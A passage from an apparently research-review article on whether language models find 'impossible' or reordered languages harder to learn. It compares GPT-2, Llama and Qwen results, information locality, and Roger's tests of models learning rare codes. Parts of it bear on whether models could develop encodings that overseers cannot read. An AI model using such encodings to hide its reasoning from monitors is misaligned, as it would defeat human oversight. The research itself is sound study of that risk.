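Papadopoulos and colleagues illustrate this with the multiplication table. Someone who reads "3 × 4 = 12" from left to right can't predict either factor, so each carries about 3.2 bits of information, and the answer then carries none. From right to left, the 2 carries about 2.8 bits, the 1 carries 1.6, the 4 carries 2 and the 3 carries none. The total is about 6.3 bits in both directions, but the first reader has to multiply and the second has to find factors. With very large numbers, multiplying is easy and factoring is so hard that no practical learner could do it. A reversible encoding can therefore make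 text much harder to learn without making it any more random.

The length-based shuffle is reversible, because it keeps each sentence's length and reorders all sentences of the same length in the same way. Its penalty of 0.66 bits per token, three-quarters of the random shuffle's, therefore comes from the model's difficulty in learning the shuffled text, not from randomness.

The network has to learn a separate token order for every sentence length, but these orders take little space to write down. Specifying one for every length up to 50 tokens takes about 4,600 bits, or less than 600 bytes, and the networks had more than nine million sentences to learn them from. Bowers and Mitchell could still say that the separate orders make the language complex, but the difficulty lies more in using the orders than in learning them. A network that reads from left to right doesn't know how long the sentence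 will be, so it can't tell which order applies until late in the sentence.

Two other results avoid the problem of multiple orders. The even-odd shuffle applies one rule, which can be explained in a line, to every sentence, and it still raised GPT-2's perplexity by 30 percent. Luo and colleagues trained 27 GPT-2 networks of three sizes on neuroscience papers. Each network read the text forward, in reverse, or in one fixed scrambled order that covered all the text it reads at once. Perplexity on forward and reversed text differed by 0.2 to 0.7 standard deviations, depending on network size, while perplexity on scrambled text differed from both by more than two standard deviations.

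So randomness explains the difficulty of one of the twelve languages, and the number of different orders can't explain the rest. The difficult reorderings all move neighboring words apart, whereas reversal keeps them together. Kallini and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 has a bias toward information locality, the tendency of words that help predict each other to be close together. *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models* (Someya, Svete and colleagues, 2025) supports this with tests on a wider range of languages.

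### Hunter's objection to the counting test

Even a gap caused by the learner may not reflect the distinction linguists care about. Of the twelve languages, word hop is the closest to the classic examples of impossible rules. In *Kallini et al. (2024) Do Not Compare Impossible Languages with Constituency-based Ones*, Hunter (2025) argues that the experiment compared word hop with the wrong thing.

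Linguists claim that when a rule connects words that stand apart, human languages always define the connection by phrases and never by counting words. English questions are the standard example. To turn a statement with "will" into a question, English moves the main clause's "will" to the front, however many words come before it. "The dog will bark" becomes "Will the dog bark?", which moves the third word, and "The dog in the corner will bark" becomes "Will the dog in the corner bark?", which moves the sixth. Moving the third word of the longer sentence would give "In the dog the corner will bark?" The rule can't be to move the first or last "will" either, since either can belong to a clause inside a longer phrase.

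Word hop differs from the hop control in two ways. Its marker depends on counting, and it stands at a distance from the verb, while the control's marker is right next to the verb. If GPT-2 does worse on word hop, the cause may be the counting, the distance or both. The rest of the grammar doesn't help identify the cause, because both languages form questions by phrases exactly as English does.

Hunter proposes two better comparisons. One compares word hop, which places the marker by counting words, with a language that places it at the end of the verb's object. Word hop would produce "He clean it with a big S red broom", and the phrase-based language would produce "He clean it S with a big red broom". A longer object moves the phrase-based marker further from the verb, as in "He clean the bookshelf that is messy S". Both languages separate the marker from the verb, but only word hop places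 it without regard to phrases.

The other comparison keeps the hop control and replaces one of its phrase-based rules with counting. The marker would come four words after the place where an auxiliary such as "will" would go, which is usually right after the subject. "He always clean S his messy bookshelf" would become "He always clean his messy S bookshelf".

Hunter acknowledges difficulties with both designs. Building the phrase-based language requires deciding what counts as the verb's object in sentences such as "look up the number", and linguists disagree about some of these cases. In the other comparison, the control marker always follows a verb, which makes it easier to predict for reasons unrelated to counting.

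Hunter does not predict in the paper how GPT-2 would do, but Quanta Magazine reported that he expected the phrase-based language to be harder for networks to learn than word hop. That is plausible, since a network can count to four without identifying where a phrase ends. If he is right, GPT-2 would have more difficulty learning the humanly possible rule than the impossible one. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) also treats the main question as open. Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, list Hunter's comparisons among the questions still to answer.

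### A general learner with soft biases

Bowers and Mitchell and their critics disagree partly about what would count as success. Bowers and Mitchell cite the no-free-lunch theorems, under which a learner that does well on some kinds of data must do badly on others. They argue that GPT-2 was therefore bound to find some languages hard, so showing that it does proves little. They find it more telling that GPT-2 learns several impossible languages almost as easily as English, which a good model of human learning shouldn't be able to do.

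Futrell and Mahowald answer that Bowers and Mitchell have misdescribed the study, because every impossible language in it was harder than English, not just two. They also reject the test, because a learner that can learn many things besides language can still have biases that happen to suit language. These soft biases make some patterns slower or harder to learn without ruling any of them out. For example, a preference for predicting from nearby words would help with many kinds of sequence and would also favor human languages over scrambled ones.

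Both sides are partly right about the numbers. Bowers and Mitchell's count leaves out the even-odd and local shuffles, which were neither random nor different for each sentence length. But the languages called "harder than English" range from the random shuffle to full reversal, where the gap is about 1 percent and may partly reflect how the researchers scored the text. The no-free-lunch theorems don't predict which languages will be hard for a particular learner, so the ranking still provides information about GPT-2.

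Kallini and Potts think language learning is a matter of degree, in people as well as networks, rather than something that either succeeds or fails. They want to redesign networks to separate possible from impossible languages more sharply. They suggest, among other things, weakening a transformer's almost perfect memory for earlier words, which might strengthen its preference for nearby ones.

GPT-2 doesn't learn every impossible language equally easily, so Chomsky's claim, taken literally, is false for it. Ziv and colleagues later found that the pattern doesn't hold across nine languages, so even this result may depend on English. But a soft bias offers limited protection to anyone who hopes that strange encodings will be too hard for a model to learn. More training can overcome the bias, as it did for the network trained on its cipher text 40 times. The bias also hardly applies to encodings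 such as reversed English, which keep related words close together.

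## The same tests in other languages and with milder changes

English has few word endings and a fairly rigid word order, so a result about English may not hold for Finnish or Russian. Two teams repeated the GPT-2 experiments in a range of languages and came to opposite conclusions. A third team tested milder changes that would make a language rare but not impossible.

### Nine languages and six alterations

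Ziv and colleagues took 90 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each of nine languages: Danish, English, Finnish, French, German, Greek, Hebrew, Italian and Russian. They altered each language in six ways. Three were close to rules from the English experiments: full reversal, partial reversal and the length-based shuffle. A local shuffle swapped each pair of neighboring tokens, so "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" became "Green colorless sleep ideas furiously". A "switch" exchanged only the first and third tokens. In the hop language, a marker came three tokens after each verb. The marker never varied, so the network had to predict its position but not whether it was singular or plural.

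The researchers trained GPT-2 small from random weights on every version and summarized each pair of learning curves by its mean error:

ME = (1/N) · Σ (Bᵢ − Mᵢ)

Here Bᵢ is the perplexity on the real language at the i-th measurement, Mᵢ is the perplexity on the altered version, and N is the number of measurements. A negative value means the real language was easier on average, as expected from a model with a human-like bias.

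Of the 54 comparisons, 28 came out negative, the expected direction. Chance alone would give 27 on average, and would produce a split at least as uneven as 28 to 26 about 89 percent of the time (p = 0.892). The local shuffle went in the expected direction in 8 of 9 languages, but full reversal and the switch each did so in only 2 of 9. The other three alterations, including the length-based shuffle that was so hard in English, did so in 16 of 27 comparisons. In most comparisons, the two learning curves nearly coincided.

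The overall count gives equal weight to alterations that should have very different effects. Full reversal barely hurt GPT-2 in English either, and the switch moves only two tokens per sentence, so any effect would be hard to detect. Without those two alterations, the real language was easier in 24 of 36 comparisons, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time. Dropping comparisons after seeing the results is a poor way to prove a bias, but it shows how much the conclusion depends on which alterations are counted.

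The mean error also depends heavily on early training, when perplexities are high and can differ widely. Suppose the real language's perplexity is 60 points higher at the first of 30 measurements and 1 point lower at the other 29. The mean error is then about +1, which counts against the real language even though it was easier for nearly the whole run.

It is also unclear how much the results would vary if someone repeated the training. Ziv and colleagues report about 81 hours of computing, at about an hour per run. There are 81 corpora (nine languages, each with six alterations and three controls), so each apparently got one run. Where two curves nearly coincide, a second run with different starting weights could change the sign of the mean error.

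### Real languages as a group

A network might still separate real languages as a group from altered ones. To test this, Ziv and colleagues measured the lowest perplexity each network reached and the area under its learning curve, then compared two kinds of variance in each measure. Across-language variance is the spread among different languages under the same alteration, and within-language variance is the spread among the versions of one language. If impossible languages were much harder for the network to learn, altering a language should change these measures more than replacing it with another real one, so the within-language variance should be larger.

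Difficulty varied much more between languages than between versions of the same language. Russian and Italian, along with all their altered versions, were harder than every altered version of the other seven languages.

A network can fail this test and still have a consistent bias toward real languages. For example, it might have a perplexity of 20 on one language and 22 and 24 on two altered versions, and 60 on a second language and 66 and 72 on its altered versions. Its perplexity is lower on each real language than on the altered versions, but the two real languages are 40 points apart, so the variance across languages is far larger than the variance within each one. Languages also differ in perplexity for reasons unrelated to whether people can learn them. Ziv and colleagues made every word a single token, and they acknowledge that this may have put languages with many word forms at a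 disadvantage.

*Anything Goes?*, a study by researchers at Georgetown and Saarland universities, reduced such differences by using translations of the same million or so sentences. It covered 12 languages from four families. The researchers made nine altered versions of each language: one fully reversed, one with tokens swapped in pairs, and seven with reorderings from the English study. They trained three networks per version.

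In 11 of the 12 languages, the real version had a lower average perplexity than all nine altered versions at every measurement. The exception was Italian, where swapping tokens in pairs gave a slightly lower perplexity, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gaps tended to shrink as training went on, and some stopped being significant, especially in French, Italian and Portuguese.

However, real and altered languages again overlapped in perplexity when compared across languages. Real Russian, Turkish and Arabic all had higher perplexity than English shuffled in groups of three tokens. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to tell real languages from altered ones by their perplexities. It scored 0.75 out of 1 on a measure that averages its success on the two groups. There were nine altered languages for every real one, so a classifier that labeled everything "altered"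 would score about 0.47. Perplexity is therefore a useful but unreliable clue to whether a language is real.

Both studies found that GPT-2 doesn't cleanly separate real languages from altered ones. Their results differ on whether it reliably learns each language more easily than altered versions of that language, which is the comparison Kallini and colleagues made for English.

### Milder changes

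*Anything Goes?* also tested changes that affected only noun phrases. A determiner, a numeral, an adjective and a noun can appear in 24 orders, some of which seem never to occur in any language. One of those would give "She enjoyed books three the fantastically interesting a lot." The researchers imposed five fixed orders, two of them unattested, on English, Chinese, Italian and Portuguese.

All five orders gave lower perplexity than the real text in all four languages, though most of the differences were not significant. The unattested orders were no harder than the attested ones. Perplexity probably fell because these alterations are not reversible. English usually puts a numeral before an adjective but also allows "a beautiful five days". Forcing every phrase into one order removes that choice and makes the text more predictable, which could hide any difficulty with the order itself.

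A second test avoided this problem by comparing pairs of sentences, one real and one rearranged. The researchers measured how often each network gave the higher probability to the sentence in the order it was trained on. In all four languages, networks trained on the two unattested orders did so less often than networks trained on real text.

Xu and colleagues also found that the answer depended on the measure. They changed English and Japanese, which have nearly opposite word orders, by reversing one pairing at a time:

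- verb and object
- preposition (in Japanese, postposition) and noun phrase
- auxiliary and main verb
- noun and possessor
- the verb "be" and what it links to the subject

Each change produced an implausible language, because the reversed pairing no longer matched the rest of the grammar. Using both English and Japanese guards against the possibility that networks just find English-style word orders easier. If that were the case, changing English would make it harder to learn, but changing Japanese would make it easier.

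The researchers trained GPT-2 small and a masked model on 100 million words of each version, with three runs apiece. A masked model learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. By the end of training, only one of the ten altered languages, English with verbs and objects swapped, had significantly higher perplexity than its original (p = 0.03). But each comparison involved only six pairs of networks, and the lowest p-value this kind of two-sided test can give with six pairs is 0.03. The other nine results are therefore weak evidence of no difference.

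When Xu and colleagues included the perplexities from all 12 passes through the text, real English was significantly easier than all five altered versions, but real Japanese was not significantly easier than any of its own. A preference for English-style order could explain that pattern as well as a preference for consistent grammar. The evidence for a preference for consistency comes from sentence pairs that differed only in the altered rule, where networks trained on the real language did better in all ten comparisons. They did better in six on broader grammar tests. The p-values are probably too small, because they were calculated as if 12 successive measurements of the same network were independent.

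The altered corpora also contain errors. To swap a verb with its object, a program must first identify both. Team members checked samples by hand and found that 96 percent of the swaps of English auxiliaries and verbs were correct, but only 74 percent of the verb-object swaps and 59 percent of the swaps involving "be". Many of the mistakes were small. For example, in a sentence that began "he was active in", the program moved "was" only one word along instead of to the end. Sentence quality still averaged above 4 out of 5 for every corpus.

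Xu and colleagues acknowledge that noise could explain some or all of their findings. The English verb-object corpus, which had significantly higher perplexity at the end of training, also had the lowest quality rating of the five English corpora. But they point out that most of the altered languages ended up about as predictable as the originals. Random errors would have kept perplexity higher however long training lasted.

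### Why the results conflict

The English study by Kallini and colleagues and the two multilingual ones all used GPT-2 small, but they trained it differently.

| | English only | Nine languages (Ziv) | Twelve languages (*Anything Goes?*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | BabyLM, about 100 million words | Wikipedia, 90 million tokens per language | Translations, about 10 million words in English |
| Tokens | Often parts of words | Whole words | Often parts of words |
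| Training steps | 3,000 | 3,000 | 1,200 |
| Learning-rate warm-up | Yes | No | Yes |
| Runs per version | 5 | Apparently 1 | 3 |

The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, may matter most. In the English study, shuffling tokens broke up words such as "bookshelf" and removed some of the easiest predictions in the text, such as "lf" after "books" and "he". With whole-word tokens, shuffling leaves every word intact. Ziv and colleagues don't expect their tokenizer to affect comparisons within a language, but it could affect them in this way. If so, some of the difficulty in the English study came from broken words rather than unnatural grammar. Running the same shuffles with both kinds of token would show how much.

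The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the weights. Warm-up starts it low and raises it gradually to steady the early steps. *Anything Goes?* cites Kallini and colleagues' finding that a different warm-up schedule did not change the order of difficulty. But Ziv and colleagues used no warm-up, and the mean error depends heavily on early training.

The amount of text is a less likely cause. *Anything Goes?* repeated the English experiment with a tenth of the text and got exactly the same ranking of languages. Wikipedia's longer sentences should, if anything, have made the length-based shuffle harder for Ziv and colleagues' networks, because the shuffle can move words farther in a longer sentence.

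Ziv and colleagues accept that these choices could have changed their results, but argue that the result shouldn't depend on such details if ease of learning explains which languages exist. Their argument is a good reason not to draw conclusions about human language from one set of learning curves. It is less of a problem for the narrower claim that some reorderings are harder for this network to learn.

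The choice of baseline matters too. Wang and Ma (2026), in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, put "NOT" at the start of sentences with an even number of words and at the end of those with an odd number. They compared this language to normal English without an added word, so any difference reflects both the counting rule and the extra token. After training on 10,000 simple generated sentences, GPT-2's final loss (its average surprisal in natural-log units) was nearly twice as high for this language as for normal English. On BabyLM, it was 3 percent lower than for normal English.

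Wang and Ma also tested full reversal. On BabyLM, the final loss was 3.54 for reversed English and 2.81 for normal English, so perplexity was about twice as high on the reversed text. Jia and colleagues had found a gap of 1 percent, and Papadopoulos and colleagues about 2 percent. Wang and Ma's result is weak evidence of a much larger effect, because they ran each condition only once and the loss on the reversed text fluctuated widely. Their recurrent networks showed little difference between any of the languages, much as Mitchell and Bowers had found.

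Even a consistent gap in perplexity may not affect how well a network can use the language. Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024), in *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, trained GPT-2 networks of three sizes on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers, either as written or with every character in reverse order. They gave each network 200 pairs of abstracts, each pair containing a real abstract and a version with altered findings, and counted the one with the lower perplexity as the network's choice. The backward networks had higher perplexity on ordinary test passages but chose at least as accurately as the forward ones. The largest networks of both kinds were more accurate than human experts.

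The perplexity comparison is imperfect because the forward and backward networks split text into different tokens. The accuracy comparison avoids this problem because each network compared two abstracts in its own format. Janarthan, Haley and Goldwater (2026), in *When transformers learn "impossible" languages, what do they learn?*, point out that researchers have mostly inferred a bias toward human languages from how efficiently networks learn. Luo and colleagues' backward networks learned somewhat less efficiently but could still recognize a plausible neuroscience result in text that hardly anyone could read.

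### Keeping related words close

Information locality offers a more precise way to predict difficulty than asking whether a language is "possible". Consider two reversible reorderings of the sentence "The old dog slowly chased a small cat":

- Reversal: "cat small a chased slowly dog old The"
- Every other word first, then the rest: "The dog chased small old slowly a cat"

After reversal, "old" is still next to "dog" and "small" next to "cat". In the second version, "old" is three places from "dog" and "small" is four from "cat". In a 40-word sentence, the same reordering would put neighboring words about 20 places apart. Both versions keep all the information, but a reader who could remember only the last few words would find the second much harder to predict.

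Someya and colleagues turned this idea into a measure called m-local entropy, the average uncertainty about the next symbol when only the previous m − 1 symbols are known:

H(next symbol | previous m − 1 symbols)

They made 123 reversible reorderings of a newspaper corpus of about 5 million tokens. A perfect predictor with all the preceding text would predict them all equally well. With only three preceding symbols (m = 4), the estimated uncertainty was 2.92 for English, 2.98 for reversed English, 3.76 for an even-odd shuffle and 4.60 for the length-based shuffle.

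The researchers trained transformers and recurrent networks on all the corpora. At m = 4, local entropy accounted for about 92 percent of the variation in how well the networks predicted the text. That figure may overstate the relationship, because all but four of the corpora were versions of two kinds of shuffle. But the relationship also held for 225 artificial languages that Someya and colleagues generated with small random automata, which write symbols as they move between a fixed set of states. They note that both results are correlations, so another property that tends to accompany locality could be the cause.

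*Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs* (McInnerney, Storks and colleagues, 2026) tested locality more directly, using languages built from six symbols, which we can write as the letters a to f. The text came from several independent streams of three-letter groups, and each stream had its own pattern. For example, the pattern "up one letter, then up two" gives "abd", "bce" and "cdf". The first letter of each group is random, and the pattern determines the other two.

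Suppose three streams supply the groups "abd", "fed" and "ace". The control language writes the groups one after another, "abdfedace". The antilocal language takes one letter from each stream in turn, "afabecdde". The two letters before each letter then come from other streams and don't help predict it, while the letter three places back does. With more streams, the researchers could put the helpful letter as many as nine places back without adding any randomness.

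The GPT-2 networks learned all of these languages almost perfectly, coming within 1 percent of the best possible average of 0.86 bits per letter. But they learned the antilocal languages more slowly than the controls, and the delay generally grew with distance. Most of the difference came in the first 5,000 steps. The studies in the table above stopped after 3,000 steps or fewer. Steps in different experiments aren't directly comparable, but a network stopped too soon can look unable to learn a language that it is only learning slowly.

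A masked model learned the antilocal languages as easily as the controls. McInnerney and colleagues suggest that the bias may therefore come from predicting tokens in order, though they note that the two models differ in other ways too. The artificial languages were also far simpler than any human language.

Locality may affect how well networks translate altered text back into English. In *Language Re-generation*, Mohammadi, Frank and colleagues (2026) took networks that Kallini and colleagues had trained on altered English and fine-tuned them on 100,000 pairs of altered and original sentences from transcribed speech. The networks exactly restored about 29 percent of partly reversed sentences, 17 percent of sentences shuffled within groups of three tokens, and 23 percent of sentences shuffled completely at random.

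Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that recovery gets harder as locality breaks down, but the exact matches don't follow that order. Their measure of recovered grammatical relations fits better, falling from 0.67 to 0.53 to 0.51 out of 1. However, the last two scores are close, and the random shuffle improved most over its scrambled input, which scored 0.18. The effect of locality was much clearer in longer sentences from books, where almost no randomly shuffled sentence was recovered exactly.

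Locality also explains part of what Ziv and colleagues found. The two alterations that most often failed to make a language harder to learn were full reversal, which keeps neighbors together, and the switch, which disturbs only the start of a sentence. Swapping tokens in pairs, which moves half of all neighbors three places apart, made languages harder most consistently. The length-based shuffle doesn't fit this pattern, because it scatters words more widely than the pair swap but made languages harder less often.

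### Using the failures

Bowers and Mitchell treat a network's success with some impossible languages as proof that it is a bad model of human learning. Kallini and Potts would instead use such results to find out what biases the network has. They propose a cycle in which researchers start with clear examples of possible and impossible languages, train networks on closely matched pairs, and work out which biases explain the results. The researchers would then state how each bias might correspond to something in human cognition, redesign the network to separate the two kinds of language better, and test it again.

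In this approach, differences between models and people are as useful as similarities. GPT-2's success with reversed English suggests that its bias has far more to do with the distance between related words than with their direction. The masked model's success with antilocal languages suggests that the bias depends on how a network makes its predictions. Researchers can test both ideas by changing one feature of the network at a time. They can also test how much the bias depends on the network's size, since Jia and colleagues report that scaling up makes impossible languages learnable.

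Kallini and Potts don't think networks can yet show which languages are humanly possible. They would use a network's behavior as evidence about unclear cases only once they trusted its results on clear ones. GPT-2 doesn't yet meet that standard, because its results even on clear cases still vary between experimental setups.

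## Whether larger models still find impossible languages harder

GPT-2 small has about 120 million weights, and most language models in use today are far larger. Jia and colleagues tested whether larger models have the same trouble with altered English. They applied Kallini and colleagues' rules to a 10-million-word version of BabyLM and trained eight models on the resulting text: GPT-2, two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.2, and five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The largest has 14 billion weights.

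They conclude that scale makes impossible languages learnable. Most of the perplexity gaps do shrink, but the models differ in much more than size.

### The gaps from GPT-2 to Qwen

The table gives each altered language's perplexity gap over its control, in percent, for six of the eight models. Model sizes are in billions of weights (B). Jia and colleagues give no Qwen results for full reversal or token hop.

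| Language | GPT-2 | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reverse | 1.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | – | – | – |
| Token hop | 8.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | – | – | – |
| Partial reverse | 9.9 | 7.6 | 6.9 | 5.5 | 4.7 | 2.9 |
| Word hop | 32.9 | 14.5 | 13.2 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Even-odd shuffle | 30.3 | 17.0 | 15.0 | 13.3 | 12.1 | 10.1 |
| Length-based shuffle | 58.3 | 39.3 | 36.6 | 21.8 | 22.5 | 17.0 |
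| Random shuffle | 83.9 | 88.2 | 91.8 | 33.6 | 39.4 | 39.3 |

Fully reversed English was slightly easier than its control for both Llama models. For the 3B model, the perplexities were 4.18 for reversed English and 4.20 for the control, too close to mean much. In another of the team's experiments, apparently with the same model, reversed English was slightly harder, at 5.07 against 5.00.

The random shuffle is the exception to the downward trend. Its gap grew with model size within both families. This is expected, because a better model gets more help from word order in normal English and so loses more when the order carries no information.

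### What the percentages measure

On the even-odd shuffle, GPT-2's gap of 30.3 percent is 0.38 bits per token, and the 14B Qwen's gap of 10.1 percent is 0.14 bits. Over a ten-token sentence, the penalty falls from 3.8 bits to 1.4. But the larger models also need far fewer bits for English itself:

| Model | Bits per token, English | Bits per token, even-odd | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.54 | 4.92 | 8% |
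| Llama 3B | 2.14 | 2.34 | 9% |
| Qwen 14B | 1.30 | 1.44 | 11% |

Measured as a share of the bits needed for English, the penalty doesn't shrink. The penalty for the length-based shuffle doesn't shrink either, at 15 percent for GPT-2, 21 percent for Llama 3B and 17 percent for Qwen 14B. But the penalty for word hop falls from 9 percent for GPT-2 to 1 percent for Qwen 14B, so the evidence of improvement is much stronger for this counting rule than for the shuffles.

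The percentage increase in bits is better than the percentage increase in perplexity for comparing models that split text into different tokens, as these three families do. Suppose a sentence takes 40 bits to predict in English and 44 in an altered version, an increase of 10 percent. If a tokenizer splits each version into ten tokens, the perplexities are 16 and 21, a gap of 32 percent. If it splits each into eight, they are 32 and 45, a gap of 41 percent.

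That doesn't remove every effect of the tokenizer. The shuffles move tokens, so a tokenizer that splits words differently produces a different altered language. Many researchers compare models by bits per byte of text instead of bits per token, but *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) calls it a myth that this measure is independent of the tokenizer.

Qwen's perplexities also look too low. In a sentence of ten different tokens, random order alone adds about 2.2 bits of uncertainty per token, yet the 14B model's perplexity on the random shuffle was 3.44, or 1.8 bits per token in total. Short sentences and repeated words reduce the uncertainty from random order somewhat, but probably not enough to explain such a low perplexity.

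One possible explanation is padding, the filler tokens that programs add to make sentences the same length. A model predicts padding almost perfectly, so including it in the average would lower every perplexity and narrow every gap. If half the scored tokens were padding, the 14B model's true gap on the even-odd shuffle would be 21 percent, not 10. The percentage increase in bits would stay the same, because padding would lower both averages by the same proportion.

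Comparisons within a model family avoid most of these problems, and they show a weaker effect of size. From the 0.5B Qwen model to the 7B, a fourteenfold increase, the even-odd gap fell by about one percentage point and the length-based gap rose slightly. Most of the improvement came between 7B and 14B. Jia and colleagues report one figure per model and language, with no range across repeated runs, so that improvement could be specific to one training run.

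Size also can't explain why the 0.5B Qwen had smaller gaps than the 3B Llama on every altered language that both models learned. All the results are for English, but Ziv and colleagues found that even GPT-2's preference for real over altered text was inconsistent across languages.

### Grammar and meaning

Jia and colleagues explain their results by proposing that small models depend on grammatical patterns and do badly when a rule disrupts them, while large models rely on what the sentence means rather than on its word order. They call the relevant property "semantic coherence", which is how easily a language's structure conveys meaning, and they give it three levels. Normal English preserves both syntax and meaning. The reversible alterations damage the syntax but preserve the meaning, because a learner that works out the rule can recover the original sentence. The random shuffle preserves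 neither.

These levels distinguish reversible languages from irreversible ones but don't explain the differences among the reversible ones. Full reversal and the length-based shuffle are on the same level, yet Llama 3B has no gap for full reversal and a 37 percent gap for the shuffle. Jia and colleagues say the shuffles have lower coherence, but they measure coherence only by the levels. Information locality explains this difference better, since only the shuffle scatters neighboring words.

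Their other evidence comes from interfering with the models' layers. Each layer of a transformer has an attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward module, which processes each token separately. The researchers disabled one module at a time and recorded how much perplexity rose. In a second test, they added random noise to a layer. They ran both tests on GPT-2 and three sizes of Qwen, using the random shuffle, partial reverse and word hop, along with the controls.

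Disabling a feed-forward module raised perplexity two to ten times as much as disabling an attention module. Upper layers generally mattered two to three times as much as lower ones, while noise did more damage in the lower layers. Both effects shrank as the models grew, as did the differences between altered and normal English. Earlier research had linked lower layers with syntax and upper layers with meaning, so Jia and colleagues took the results as a sign that larger models process meaning more robustly and depend less on syntax.

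The shrinking effects are weak evidence for this. They are rises in perplexity measured in points, and the models started from very different levels. A 10 percent rise is 2.3 points for GPT-2 but 0.25 for the 14B Qwen, so the same proportional damage looks about nine times smaller in the larger model. Disabling one layer also removes a smaller share of a deeper network than of GPT-2, which has twelve layers.

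The 14B Qwen doesn't fit the account either, because its lower layers mattered more than its upper ones. By the team's own interpretation, this would mean that the largest model depended most on syntax. The team never asked a model what an altered sentence meant. Janarthan and colleagues find that much of this research lacks that kind of direct test.

### Models that already know English

A simpler explanation is that the large models had already learned English. Jia and colleagues say they fine-tuned the billion-weight models, which means they started from the weights that Meta and Alibaba had released. They report that Llama had been trained on 9 trillion tokens and Qwen on 18 trillion. The 10 million words of altered text are roughly a millionth of Llama's earlier training data.

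Jia and colleagues don't say whether their GPT-2 started with random weights, as Kallini and colleagues' networks did, or with OpenAI's released weights. If the weights were random, the comparison between GPT-2 and the larger models is mostly between a network with no prior training on English and networks with a great deal of it. If they were OpenAI's, the gap in prior training is smaller but still very large. Jia and colleagues count training text and computing power as part of scale, along with the number of weights. Their conclusion may hold on that definition, but the experiment can't separate the effect of network size from that of prior training on English.

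The large models may have read the test sentences in their original form. BabyLM draws on public sources that are common in pretraining data, including Project Gutenberg books, film subtitles and Simple English Wikipedia. Jia and colleagues don't report checking for overlap. Overlap could narrow the gaps, because a model that has memorized a passage needs to learn only the reordering rule to predict the altered version. It wouldn't necessarily do so, since it would also make normal English easier to predict.

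The study therefore shows only that pretrained Llama and Qwen models could learn an unnatural encoding from examples, though somewhat less well when the rule scattered neighboring words. The results provide little evidence on whether a large network would learn such an encoding as its first language, or whether a model would arrive at one without examples.

An earlier experiment shows how much depends on what a model already knows. *Oolong* (Wu, Tamkin and Papadimitriou, 2022) fine-tuned pretrained masked models on a standard set of language-understanding tasks in altered versions of English. Some versions changed the word order, for example by reversing it or imitating French or Japanese. Another kept the order but shuffled the model's table of word representations, so that each word received another word's representation, as in a cipher.

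The models largely recovered from the changes in order, especially after further training on 15 million tokens of altered text. They didn't recover from the swapped vocabulary, even with the same extra training. A network with random weights has no word meanings to unlearn, so swapping the vocabulary should make almost no difference to it. Mitchell and Bowers's recurrent network started with random weights, and it did nearly as well on its cipher text as on English.

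An encoding can therefore be hard for a pretrained model for very different reasons than it is for a new network. Every language Jia and colleagues tested keeps English words, so their models could reuse most of what they had already learned.

### Large networks trained from random weights

To isolate the effect of size, researchers would have to train large networks from random weights on both normal and altered text. A few teams have done this for reversal, the mildest of the reorderings, but not for the shuffles that were hardest for GPT-2 to learn.

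Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Modeling in Large Language Models*, trained the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on web text with whole passages reversed. When they started from Meta's released weights, the loss on reversed text was high at first, dropped sharply within a few training steps, and then stayed above the loss on normal text. When they started from random weights, the two losses were nearly equal throughout training. They found the same pattern in English, German, Korean and Arabic.

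One would expect this sharp drop from a model adapting what it already knows. The remaining penalty seems to come from earlier training on forward text, since the networks trained from scratch did not show it. Pretraining thus gave the model a preference for normal order but also helped it adapt to reversed order. However, Yu and colleagues say in places that the model trained from scratch learned both directions at once. If so, each direction could have helped it learn the other.

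A small difference could also be too slight to see in their curves, and Papadopoulos and colleagues found one that grows with model size. They trained networks from scratch in six sizes, from 5 million to 405 million weights. In English, the smallest network's loss was 0.3 percent lower on backward text than on forward text, while the largest network's was 0.8 percent higher. In French, loss on backward text was 0.2 percent higher for the smallest network and 2.7 percent higher for the largest. The difference also grew when the networks could read more text at once, which suggests that larger networks exploit long-range patterns that are easier to use in the forward direction.

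In *LEDOM*, Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained models with two and seven billion weights on 435 billion tokens of reversed text. For comparison, they trained a forward model of each size with the same design, tokenizer and data. The reverse models learned more slowly and ended with a higher loss. They also did worse on most tests, even with the questions reversed to match their training. The larger reverse model correctly answered 39 percent of questions in a trivia test, compared with 57 percent for the forward model of the same size.

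The difference was greatest on tasks that require reasoning. On grade-school math problems, the forward model's score rose from 3 percent at the smaller size to 17 percent at the larger, while the reverse model stayed below 2 percent at both. Yin and colleagues note that such tasks may understate what a reverse model can do. A model that writes a solution backward produces the last steps first, so it can't use the early steps to calculate the later ones. A network may therefore find reversed English easy to predict but still reason poorly in it.

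## Trained models faced with unfamiliar codes

A code that replaces English words gives a pretrained model much less to reuse than the altered languages that Jia and colleagues tested. In 2025, Fabien Roger, a researcher at Anthropic, ran quick experiments on how well trained models pick up such codes from examples. The models did so badly that he thought reinforcement learning was unlikely to teach them an incomprehensible language within the next few years.

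### A name for every letter

One of Roger's codes replaced each letter with a randomly chosen name and joined the names together. If "Maria" stood for c, "Tom" for a and "Ivan" for t, "cat" would become "MariaTomIvan". He wanted a code that hardly anyone on the internet uses. He fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and some medium-sized internal Anthropic models on text in this code, without showing them any passage next to its translation.

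The models predicted the encoded text poorly and could barely write it. Even after training on encoded questions and answers, they produced answers that mostly decoded to gibberish. The code used a fixed lookup table and was therefore reversible, so randomness can't explain this.

The same models did much better with codes that are common online, such as base64 and letter-substitution ciphers. They also did better with rare codes when Roger added translation pairs to the training text. He suspects that people overestimate how well models handle codes because they usually test them on popular ones, which the models probably learned in pretraining, partly from pages that give the translation.

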